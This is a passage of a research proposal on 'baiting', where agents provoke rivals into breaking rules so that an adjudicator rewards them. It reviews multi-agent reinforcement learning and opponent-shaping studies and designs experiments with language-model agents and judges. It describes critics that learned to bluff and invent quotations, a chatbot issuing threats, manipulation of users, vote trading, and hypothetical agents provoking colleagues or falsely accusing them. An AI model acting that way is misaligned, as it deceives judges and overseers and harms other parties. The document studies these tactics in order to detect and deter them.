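Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied a simpler world with plentiful berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. Starting a hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the berries it eats are worth only 1 point each. An agent that fires the beam loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35. In some versions, eating the poisonous berry is also taboo. The other agents then see an agent that breaks the taboo in a different colour, and whoever hits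 it gains a net 15 points.

Without the taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because too much happened between eating the berry and feeling its effect. With the taboo, they learned first to punish violations and later to comply. A second taboo, against a harmless berry, helped them learn faster, apparently because it gave them more violations to practise on. It helped only in the middle of training.

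The agents' failure without the taboo suggests that in a test of baiting, the adjudicator should rule quickly.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a learner watched three experienced agents and picked up most of their norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods needed millions. It also sometimes inferred a rule that nobody was following, just because the others always avoided certain situations. An adjudicator that learned its rules this way might punish harmless behaviour, which a baiter could exploit.

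### What the berry worlds leave out

An agent can already gain from another's punishment in both berry worlds. In Köster's world, a punisher earns nearly as much from hitting a marked agent once as from eating four berries. In Vinitsky's world, freezing a rival leaves more berries for everyone else nearby.

These environments give agents no easy way to make another agent break a rule. An agent in Köster's world could try eating all the permitted berries near a rival, but berries are so plentiful that this would hardly work. Eating a taboo berry also has no victim for a ruling to compensate, and the reward goes to whichever agent fires the beam.

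Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to rewarding agents when another agent is penalized. A detector flags agents that break a regulation, such as a limit on harvesting. Each other agent's training reward is its own income minus a fraction of the flagged agents' average income. If the fraction is a half and the only flagged agent earns 4 points, every other agent loses 2 points of training reward, and gets them back if the flagged agent's income falls to zero.

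This gives agents a reason to impoverish a rival that the detector has flagged, but no reason to get a rival flagged, because a rival's income does not reduce their reward until then. An agent could still benefit indirectly if a boycott drove the rival away from a shared resource. In the experiment below, agents gain directly from a ruling, and the experimenter can switch that gain off.

### The proposed experiment

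The following experiment is a proposal, and all its numbers are made up. Two agents, A and B, share a berry patch. A can step into B's path, which makes B miss a berry. A loses 0.3 points for the time this takes and doesn't get the berry, which rots. B can fire a beam at A, which makes A lose 1 point. A scripted adjudicator can fine B 4 points for firing, and it rules within a few steps.

The experimenter varies what the adjudicator sees and where the fine goes. An adjudicator that sees only B's shot always fines B. One that sees the whole history excuses B if A obstructed B in the previous ten steps. The fine either goes to A or disappears. These choices give four versions of the world.

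In the simplest case, B follows a fixed script. It fires at A with probability 0.45 after an obstruction and 0.15 after a neutral act, such as A stepping somewhere harmless. The table shows how much better or worse off A is, on average, if it obstructs B instead of doing something neutral:

| What the adjudicator sees | Fine goes to A | Fine disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Only B's shot | +0.6 | −0.6 |
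| The whole history | −1.2 | −0.6 |

Baiting is worthwhile only in the top left cell, where A gains 4 points and loses 1 from each shot, a net gain of 3. Obstructing B there therefore earns A 0.45 × 3 − 0.3 = 1.05, compared with 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 for a neutral act. The bottom left value is the lowest because an A that obstructs B there forfeits the fines it would get for unprovoked shots.

The adjudicator that sees the history excuses B but doesn't fine A. If it did fine A, A might obstruct less just to avoid fines, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of removing the gain from baiting.

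The fine must also be in points. If the adjudicator instead froze B for 25 steps, as the beam does in Vinitsky's environment, A would have the patch to itself during that time and would gain from the ruling even when the penalty was supposed to benefit nobody.

When the fine goes to A as points, A has a verdict reward. To test for baiting under an outcome reward, the experimenter could instead give A points only at the end of the episode, and only if A has collected at least 50 berries. The adjudicator would then fine B in berries and either give them to A or destroy them. Rewarding A for finishing with more berries than B would be a mistake, because destroying B's berries would then also help A.

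A direct reward, paid whenever B fires at A, would show whether A can learn to provoke B at all.

### Measuring the induced violation rate

The simulator can save its state just before A obstructs B and replay events from there. In half of the replays A obstructs B as before, and in the other half A makes a neutral move. The experimenter counts how often B fires within the next ten steps. If B fires in 45% of the replays with the obstruction and 15% of those without it, the induced violation rate is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

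Learning has to be off during the replays so that the replays don't change the agents. Köster and colleagues similarly took agents out of training at various stages, switched off learning and put each one in an empty room with a single berry or another agent. They ran many copies of the same agent to see how quickly it ate the berry or fired.

In the neutral replays, A should also avoid obstructing B for the rest of the ten steps. If A could obstruct B one step after its neutral move, the two halves of the replays would look alike and the rate would be too low. The choice of neutral move matters too, since standing still in a narrow passage, for example, would also block B. The experimenter should make that choice before seeing any results.

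With a scripted target, though, this rate doesn't measure what A has learned, because the script sets it at 0.30 even for an untrained A that bumps into B by accident. Training changes how often A obstructs B, so the experimenter should also multiply the rate by the number of obstructions per episode. If A obstructs B twice per episode before training and ten times afterwards, induced violations rise from 0.6 to 3 per episode.

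### Taking the adjudicator away

A's behaviour counts as baiting only if it persists because of the rulings. Even a large rise in induced violations wouldn't prove this, since A might obstruct B to keep it away from the berries, and B might shoot back without A gaining anything from the shot.

The experimenter can test this by removing the adjudicator and continuing to train A. Against the scripted B, each obstruction then changes from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 0.6. A should gradually stop obstructing B if it was doing so for the fines, but carry on if it was competing for berries. In the first case, bringing the adjudicator back should revive the behaviour.

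Switching the adjudicator off and watching A for a few episodes wouldn't be enough, because an agent that can't see whether the adjudicator is present will keep baiting until further training changes its policy.

A second copy of each trained agent should continue for the same length of time with the adjudicator in place, because behaviour can also change for other reasons. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they kept training it in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose early on and then fell, and they couldn't establish why.

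If B is also learning, removing the adjudicator changes B's incentives too. B is no longer fined for firing, so it may fire more, and A may stop obstructing it just to avoid getting hit. It would be better to keep fining B without giving the fine to A, which removes A's gain and leaves B's incentives the same.

### Can a baiter keep a learning target angry?

A scripted B doesn't learn from its fines, but a B that learns may stop retaliating as they add up. A learning B also needs a reason to fire, so in this version a hit pushes A away from the patch for a few steps. In Köster's world, punishment of agents that broke a taboo first rose and then fell as the agents learned to comply. Baiting could also rise and then fall, so the experimenter should measure induced violations throughout training.

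A baiter would do better if it could influence what B learns, which is the aim of opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, set out how LOLA does this. An ordinary learner improves its expected return V(a, b), where a is its own policy and b is its opponent's, and treats b as fixed. LOLA instead improves

V(a, b + Δb),

where Δb is the change that the opponent's next learning step will make to b. Since Δb depends on a, LOLA's update includes an extra term. This multiplies how much a change in the opponent's policy would help the agent by how much the agent's own policy affects the direction of that change.

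In the experiment, A benefits when B fires more often, as long as the fine goes to A. A can teach B to fire more by giving up the patch whenever B fires, so that firing seems to work. LOLA might therefore lead A to act intimidated by B's shots while collecting the fines.

LOLA looks only one step ahead, and in its basic form it needs access to the opponent's policy. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats a whole series of episodes as one long game. Between episodes, the opponent learns and M-FOS chooses its next policy. M-FOS is trained to maximise its total reward over the series, so it can accept a bad episode now if this makes the opponent easier to exploit later.

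Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Against an ordinary learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting, whatever M-FOS did, so learning from experience left it worse off.

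M-FOS did this by copying the learner's previous moves until the learner became cooperative. It then alternated between defecting and a strategy that made cooperation worthwhile for the learner but gave M-FOS a higher reward. The learner kept adjusting, but too slowly to find the best response before M-FOS switched again.

A baiter could exploit a learning target in the same way, by letting B's shots succeed for a while and then collecting fines until B began to hold back. B could keep retaliating even though restraint would earn it more. This is only a guess, because the prisoner's dilemma has no adjudicator.

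To do this, A needs a memory that lasts from one episode to the next. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), agents played matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A shaping agent with memory scored 0.9 on average, while its learning opponent scored −0.9. A shaping agent that could see back only one step scored close to zero.

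In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS could also read its opponent's policy directly, an advantage a real baiter wouldn't have. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* with DUOS, which learns a rule for updating an agent's policy. Once trained, the rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and observations from play. DUOS had the best average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, some of which could read their opponents' policies or parameters.

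The proposed experiment should compare an ordinary A with a shaping A, which plans around B's learning. Both should face a B that learns. If only the shaping A keeps induced violations high to the end of training, then targets that learn protect themselves against ordinary agents but not against shaping agents.

### An ally instead of an adjudicator

In another version, a third agent, C, takes the adjudicator's place. C sees either just the shot or the whole history. When it sees B hit A, it takes 4 berries from B and either gives them to A or destroys them. If C follows the same script as the adjudicator, A should behave the same way, since A's payoffs are identical.

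If C also learns, it needs its own reason to intervene, such as a share of the berries it takes from B. It may then help A even when it saw A start the fight, as NATO did with the Kosovo rebels. If so, showing the whole history to C should reduce baiting less than showing it to the adjudicator. C could also learn to attack B even when no violation has occurred, and then A would not need to bait.

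With three learners, the shaping method has to handle more than one opponent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one that does, called Advantage Alignment, which also works when agents see only part of the world. It reinforces actions that help the other agents when an agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt them when it has done worse. An agent trained this way might also make a good B, because it would tend to retaliate after an obstruction without being scripted to.

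### How many training runs?

Each training run starts from different randomly initialized networks and produces one version of A. Running a thousand episodes with that agent measures its behavior precisely, but doesn't show how often training produces agents like it. The experimenter should therefore calculate one result per run and compare runs. Köster and colleagues did this with 15 separately trained populations for each set of rules.

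With 400 replays of each kind, the induced violation rate for a single agent would be accurate to within about 0.06. More replays would reduce this error but wouldn't make up for too few runs.

A may learn to bait in some runs and not in others, so the average could be misleading. Suppose A baits in five of 20 runs in the top left cell of the table and in none of 20 runs in another cell. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time (Fisher's exact test). With ten runs per cell, A would have to bait in five of the ten runs in the top left cell to give equally good evidence. Twenty runs for each of the four cells, with both a scripted and a learning B, come to 160 runs before adding the ally or the shaping methods, which is a reason to keep the world small.

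### Reading the results

These are the main patterns that the experiment could produce with a scripted B:

| Result across runs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A obstructs more in the top left cell than in the other three, and stops when the fine no longer goes to A | A learned to bait |
| A obstructs about equally in all four cells, and continues without the adjudicator | A is competing for berries |
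| A provokes B under direct reward, but doesn't in the top left cell | Rulings alone don't teach A to bait in this world |
| A doesn't provoke B even under direct reward | The test is inconclusive |

The first result would be most convincing under outcome reward, but even then it would apply only to agents and worlds like these.

Competition for berries is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Vinitsky and colleagues note that their agents also fired the beam to compete for food, so hits weren't always punishment. In the proposed world, the berry that B misses rots, but A might still gain if obstruction slowed B down and left more of the patch uneaten. If this gave A 0.8 points per obstruction, every value in the payoff table would rise by that amount. Obstruction would then benefit A in both cells where the fine disappears, even though A had nothing to gain from a ruling. A should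 still obstruct most in the top left cell, so the experimenter should look for that difference.

A may also learn to collect fines more easily by staying within B's range and waiting, since B sometimes fires without provocation. The replays would reveal this if some of them used moving A out of range as the neutral act. Waiting near an agent known to shoot could itself be a set-up, so the experimenter should record it separately from obstruction.

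If A doesn't bait, it may not have tried obstructing B often enough to learn the tactic. The direct-reward check only partly rules this out, because a reward for every shot is much easier to learn from than a reward for reaching 50 berries. The experimenter could start some runs with an A that already obstructs B occasionally. If these agents keep baiting while the others never start, the incentive is enough to sustain baiting but not enough for agents to discover it.

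Using several learning algorithms would also help. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best policies, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm version scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, while the PPO version roughly tied, at −1.03 to −1.02. An experimenter who had tried only PPO might have concluded that M-FOS couldn't exploit LOLA.

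Finally, the target can be too simple. If B is scripted to fire 45% of the time after an obstruction, any competent learner should discover that obstructing B is sometimes rewarded. A more informative target would be a network that had learned to defend its berries before the adjudicator was introduced. A should train against several such networks and then be tested against new ones. If it still provokes them into firing, it has learned something general about how agents respond to obstruction.

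## A language model experiment to test for baiting

A language model may provoke a colleague because it has learned that rulings reward this, because it is imitating its training text, or because it is following an instruction to win. An experiment with language models therefore needs more comparisons than the berry patch does. The experiment described here is a proposal, and its numbers are made up unless they come from a named study.

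### The task and the complaint

Two model agents, A and B, repair a small program together. Each has ten faults to fix in its half of the program, worth one point each. Some repairs affect the other agent's half, so they have to talk. Written conduct rules forbid insults, threats and deleting the other's work without asking. The rules also require both agents to keep working and answer reasonable questions.

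When the work ends, A may file one complaint that B broke a rule. B may respond, and then a judge model rules. If the judge upholds the complaint, 4 points move from B to A. In the basic version, B can't file complaints, so A isn't penalized for provoking B.

Under verdict reward, A trains only on the points it wins from complaints. Under outcome reward, A gets 1 if it finishes with at least eight points and 0 otherwise. It can reach eight points by fixing eight faults without complaining, or by fixing four and winning a complaint.

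Debate training offers a template for this experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play two roles. A solver answered a maths question, and a critic argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model, which was not updated during training, acted as judge. It voted eight times on each debate, and each side earned its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Under verdict reward, A could likewise earn 4 points times the share of votes that uphold its complaint, which is a smoother signal than a single yes or no.

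The debates also show what A might learn instead of baiting. Without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words. The judge was easy to sway, and the critic learned to bluff, routinely inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the question.

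Inventing an insult would also be easier for A than provoking one. Complaints are therefore limited to 100 words, and a program rejects any complaint that quotes words B never wrote. A second version without this program would show which tactic A uses more often when both are available.

### Can the target be provoked?

A can't learn to bait a target that never breaks a rule, but at least one model has become abusive under pressure. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, fed ChatGPT 4.0 authentic disputes turn by turn and concluded that it can learn to be verbally violent. According to Euronews (2026), ChatGPT eventually produced insults, profanity and threats, including one to key someone's car. OpenAI told Euronews that the conversations involved GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

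Many newer models respond to abuse by withdrawing. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in July 2026. Each model had 48 conversations in which a user asked for help with a harmless task and became steadily more abusive over five messages. In response to the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange unconditionally in 24 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four models never did. Claude Opus 4.8 always offered further help but did visible work on the task in only eight responses, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5. The researchers did not record whether any model retaliated.

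The proposed rules require both agents to keep working, so withdrawal would itself be a violation, and A could bait some of these models into withdrawing without receiving an insult. Mild needling probably wouldn't be enough, though. No model ended the exchange unconditionally in its first three responses, and only four of 384 fourth responses did so. When the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting, one of 64 conversations ended this way, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones on the same tasks. A judge with the full record would see plenty of abuse from A before such a target gave up. Models may also treat a rude colleague differently from a rude user.

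The experimenter should test several targets before training. A suitable B might break a rule after 15–20% of needling messages and fewer than 5% of neutral ones. An open-weight model whose prompt describes it as impatient and proud of its work might behave this way. Mixing calm and irritable targets would also show whether A learns to tell them apart, as models trained on user ratings learned to identify users who were easy to manipulate.

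### Four judges

The experiment compares four judges, with a separate group of training runs for each:

| Judge | What it reads | How it rules |
|---|---|---|
| Last-exchanges judge | The last two messages, the complaint and B's answer | Upholds the complaint if B broke a rule |
| Full-record judge | Every message, the complaint and B's answer | Upholds the complaint if B broke a rule |
| Who-began judge | Every message, the complaint and B's answer | Weighs who began, and rejects the complaint if A provoked the violation |
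| Control judge | Nothing | Rejects every complaint |

If A learns to bait, it should do so most under the last-exchanges judge. The full-record judge may be almost as easy to exploit, because B really did break a rule and the judge isn't instructed to consider why. Any bias towards victims would make this judge even easier to exploit. The control judge serves the same purpose as removing the adjudicator from the berry patch. If A still needles B after further training under this judge, it isn't doing so to get favourable rulings.

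Telling a model judge to weigh who began a dispute may affect its judgments in ways the experimenter does not intend. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated Chinese civil trials with models as judge, plaintiff and defendant. A separate model call scored each judgment by comparing it with the real one. The average score over 30 cases was 5.47. It fell to 4.91 when the judge was told to be highly empathetic, but also to 4.84 when it was told to be formalist and to 5.09 when only the order of the evidence changed. The study gives no margins of error for these averages, and the same model, Kimi-K2.5, acted as both judge and scorer. Still, it would be wise to test a judge given this instruction on disputes with agreed answers, in case it has only become reluctant to uphold complaints.

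The judge should also read the messages instead of a summary. Chen and colleagues gave their judge summaries of the earlier stages, and the average score fell from 5.47 to 5.00 when a much smaller model wrote the summaries. If a summary left out one sneer, the full-record judge could miss the provocation, just as a last-exchanges judge might.

To find out why a judge sides with A, the experimenter can track its opinion as it reads. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) did this in a simulated trial about whether a young offender would be rearrested within three years. The judge privately recorded a prediction and a confidence level after the opening statements, after the rebuttals and before its verdict. The trial used 11 to 14 times as many tokens as a single prompt, but its predictions were hardly more accurate than those from the best simple prompts.

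The method is more useful here because a copy of the judge could read the messages one at a time and, after each, name the agent more at fault so far. If it blames A after A's sneer and switches to B after B's insult, it noticed the provocation but blamed B more in the end. If it never blames A, it missed the provocation. Chun and colleagues found that stated confidence didn't track accuracy, so the share of repeated votes that name the same agent would be a better measure of confidence than the percentage the judge states.

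A panel could also replace the single judge. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), models proposed laws for dilemmas about AI, justified them and voted, with 10 points for a winning proposal. In groups of five copies of one model, agents took 45% of their opportunities to vote for an agent that had voted for them in the previous round. In groups of ten different models, they took 16%. Group size explains part of the gap, since a random vote lands on any given agent about 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% in a group of ten. Even so, a panel that rules on complaints should consist of different models with no points at stake, because otherwise A could win by trading votes.

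### Learned, imitated or instructed

Each trained A should be compared with two untrained versions of the same model. One receives the ordinary prompt, which describes the task and the conduct rules. The other is also told to finish with as many points as possible, but not how. Suppose the version with the ordinary prompt baits in 5% of episodes, the version told to maximize points in 8%, and an A trained under the last-exchanges judge in 30%. Imitation could account for the 5%, and the added instruction has little effect. The rest of the increase came from training. If an A trained for equally long under the control judge stays near 5%, that increase came from the last-exchanges judge's rulings.

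If the version told to win also reached 30%, that would mean the model already had the tactic and only needed a reason to use it. Training could still have supplied that reason, but it wouldn't have taught the model anything new.

The ordinary prompt can ask A to treat B fairly, but A may learn to ignore that request during training. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to attack every solution. Both groups became equally adversarial because they received the same reward. Solvers told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore their instruction.

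B stays fixed at first, then trains with its own points as the reward, including deductions for complaints. In the debate experiments, one network played both roles. That would be awkward here because every update that taught A to bait would also change B. Separate networks avoid this but take twice the memory. Two-player training can also be unstable, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to make it more stable.

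If baiting fades once B starts to learn, the experimenter can find out why by pairing versions of A and B from different stages of training, as Kenton and colleagues did with solvers and critics. If an A from late in training still provokes a B from early in training and wins complaints, A has kept the tactic and only B has changed. If the late A no longer provokes the early B, A has dropped the tactic.

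The trained A should then face targets and judges that it never encountered in training. New targets show whether A can provoke models in general or has only found a phrase that upsets one model. New judges show how widely the bait would be rewarded. They can't affect A's messages, because A writes them before the ruling and without knowing who will rule. One judge with one prompt would be a poor test of how widely the bait would be rewarded. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate as a way to label answers, debate failed on two of five model pairings, and the size of its effects depended on the prompt.

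### Coding one transcript

Suppose A has been testing B's repairs. A writes, "Your date function fails again. Maybe stick to the comments, since those can't crash." B answers, "Test it yourself, then, you useless idiot." A replies that it would like to keep things respectful. In its complaint, A writes, "B called me a useless idiot while I was testing its code."

The complaint is true. The last-exchanges judge sees only an insult and a polite reply, so it will almost certainly rule against B.

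Two people code the transcript without knowing which version of A wrote it, which judge ruled or what the ruling was. They decide whether B broke a rule, whether the complaint is accurate, and whether A needled B beforehand. Small changes to the transcript lead to different codes:

| Transcript | Did B break a rule? | Is the complaint accurate? | Did A needle B first? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
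| As above | Yes | Yes, but it omits A's sneer | Yes | Suspected baiting |
| A writes only that the function fails on 29 February, and B still insults A | Yes | Yes | No | Honest reporting |
| B answers, "I'd rather finish this myself," and A complains of vicious bullying | No | No, it exaggerates | Yes | Feigned harm |
| B answers politely, and A complains that B called it an idiot | No | No, it invents the insult | Yes | False accusation |

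In the last two rows, A tried to provoke B and failed, then complained anyway. Coders should record these failed attempts too, because they show how often A tries.

Needling will be harder to code than insults. Guey and colleagues measured agreement between coders with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Their coders reached 0.82 on whether a model had flatly ended the conversation, but only 0.69 on softer forms of withdrawal. Coders looking for needling will need practice and written examples of borderline remarks.

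People can't read every episode. Hota and Jokinen used two models to sort their agents' reasons by theme and compared the models' labels with human labels for a tenth of the material. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.61 to 0.84, depending on the model and the kind of text. In this experiment, a model could screen the transcripts while people check a random tenth and every case of suspected baiting.

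If A reasons privately before it writes, the log might contain a plan to make B angry, but coders should reach their decision without it. Chun and colleagues recorded their agents' private strategies and caution that such records are plausible explanations but not necessarily faithful ones. A may also have learned to bait without ever mentioning a plan.

### Rewriting the first message

The code is only "suspected baiting" because an irritable B might have insulted A anyway. To test this, the experimenter goes back to the point just before A's sneer and replaces the sneer with a neutral message that makes the same points: "Your date function fails again. You could work on the comments next." B then responds 200 times to the sneer and 200 times to the neutral message.

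If B breaks a rule in 36 of the 200 answers to the sneer and in 8 of the 200 answers to the neutral message, the induced violation rate is 18% − 4%, or 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This would show that the sneer made B more likely to break a rule, although B would still have broken none in 82% of its answers to the sneer.

B's original insult doesn't count towards the 36, because the experimenter chose this transcript after seeing the insult. For a similar reason, the experimenter should test a random sample of A's messages as well as those that preceded an insult. Otherwise the results will exaggerate how provocative A usually is.

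With thousands of messages, a language model would have to do the rewriting, and it might change more than the tone, for example by correcting the grammar or dropping the detail about the date function. *RATE* (2024), a method for finding which features of a text a reward model responds to, deals with this by rewriting twice. Here the model would turn the sneer into a neutral message and then back into a sneer. The experimenter compares B's answers to the neutral message and the new sneer, so that any unintended changes affect both.

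Rewriting twice doesn't remove every bias. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) warns that a bias in the rewriting model carries over into the estimate. For example, if the model makes its neutral messages unusually warm, they would calm B down and make the sneer look more provocative than it was. Using two different rewriting models and having people check a sample of the rewrites would help.

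As in the berry patch, even a clear result shows only that the remark caused the violation. Evidence that A learned to bait must come from how much more often it baits after training.

### How many episodes?

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a rise in baiting from 5% of episodes to 10%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of episodes needed in each arm of the comparison is roughly

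n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by luck, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them.

This assumes that the episodes are independent, but episodes from the same training run come from the same agent. If each run supplies m episodes, and r is the correlation between episodes from the same run, the required number of episodes is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 50 episodes per run and r = 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each arm needs about 1,490 episodes from 30 separately trained agents. Collecting more episodes from each agent helps little, since each arm would still need 23 runs even with 500 episodes per run.

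Hota and Jokinen allowed for this kind of clustering and found a correlation of almost zero. But their models didn't train between runs, so each run used the same agents. Separately trained agents could differ far more.

Thirty runs for each of the four judges make 120 runs before B starts to learn. A pilot with a small model could look for a larger effect first. Detecting a rise from 5% to 30% takes only about 33 independent episodes per arm, though the pilot would still need several training runs to check whether the result is specific to one agent.

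### What remedies would cost real victims

Full records, liability for provocation and a ban on gaining from another's penalty could each make baiting less attractive. Researchers can test each rule as a further condition, training A under it from the start. They should measure how often A baits and how often the judge upholds complaints from real victims. The second measure requires scripted episodes in which B attacks A unprovoked. By the same formula, detecting a fall in the share of complaints upheld from 95% to 90% takes about 430 of these episodes under each rule.

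Full records are the mildest remedy, and the experiment already tests them with the full-record judge. They take longer to read and may expose private messages unrelated to the dispute. A could also learn to provoke B outside the record, such as in an earlier project. Full records can also hurt real victims, because almost any long collaboration contains a curt remark from each side, and B can quote the victim's as the provocation. The scripted episodes should therefore include victims who were curt with B an hour before the attack.

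Liability for provocation lets the judge fine A as well as reject its complaint. Suppose that of 100 complaints about real violations, 90 come from innocent victims and 10 from baiters. A judge that catches 80% of the baiters and wrongly suspects 10% of the victims will fine eight baiters and nine victims, so more than half of those it fines will be innocent.

The fine needed to deter baiting depends on how often the judge catches baiters. If it catches 80% of them, a baiter gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points on average from a complaint before any fine, so a fine of just over 1 point makes baiting unprofitable. A victim still gains about 3.5 points by complaining. If the judge catches only 20% of baiters, the fine has to exceed 16 points, and the victim's average gain falls to 2 points. If the judge suspects victims as often as baiters, any fine that deters baiters also deters victims. It is therefore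 better to improve the judge before raising the fine.

There is little evidence yet on how learning agents respond to such fines. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which agents could request documents, file motions or ask the judge to sanction the other side. The judge's readiness to impose sanctions was adjustable, a feature worth copying. The agent trained by reinforcement learning received a direct reward for increasing its opponent's burden, and the simulation produced tactics such as repeated document requests that raised the opponent's costs without breaking a rule.

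Badhe's published figures don't support the claim that stricter sanctions reliably reduced this exploitation. The average exploitation score was 24.6 when the judge seldom imposed sanctions and 25.7 when it usually did, with widely overlapping margins of error. Three of the four kinds of agent also had fixed policies during the tests, so they couldn't have learned to exploit less under a stricter judge. In the proposed experiment, A trains under the fine and has time to adapt.

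Liability may also create a new way to cheat. If the judge accepts provocation as an excuse, B can insult A and falsely claim that A started it. B might also learn to goad A into a sharp remark first, so that it has evidence to show the judge. The experimenter should therefore code B's messages for baiting and false accusations too.

The remaining remedy is to take the 4 points from B but not give them to A. The baiter then gains nothing, and the judge doesn't have to work out who started it. As in the berry patch, this works only because A needs a fixed number of points, not a lead over B.

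The drawback is that real victims get no compensation and have less reason to complain. If they stop complaining, B never loses points and may learn that insults carry no penalty, so the experimenter should also track how often a B that learns attacks A unprovoked. A compromise is to restore only what the victim demonstrably lost. If B deleted two of A's repairs, A would get two points back. A baiter would at best break even on such a complaint, but the victim of an insult would still get nothing, because an insult doesn't undo any repairs.
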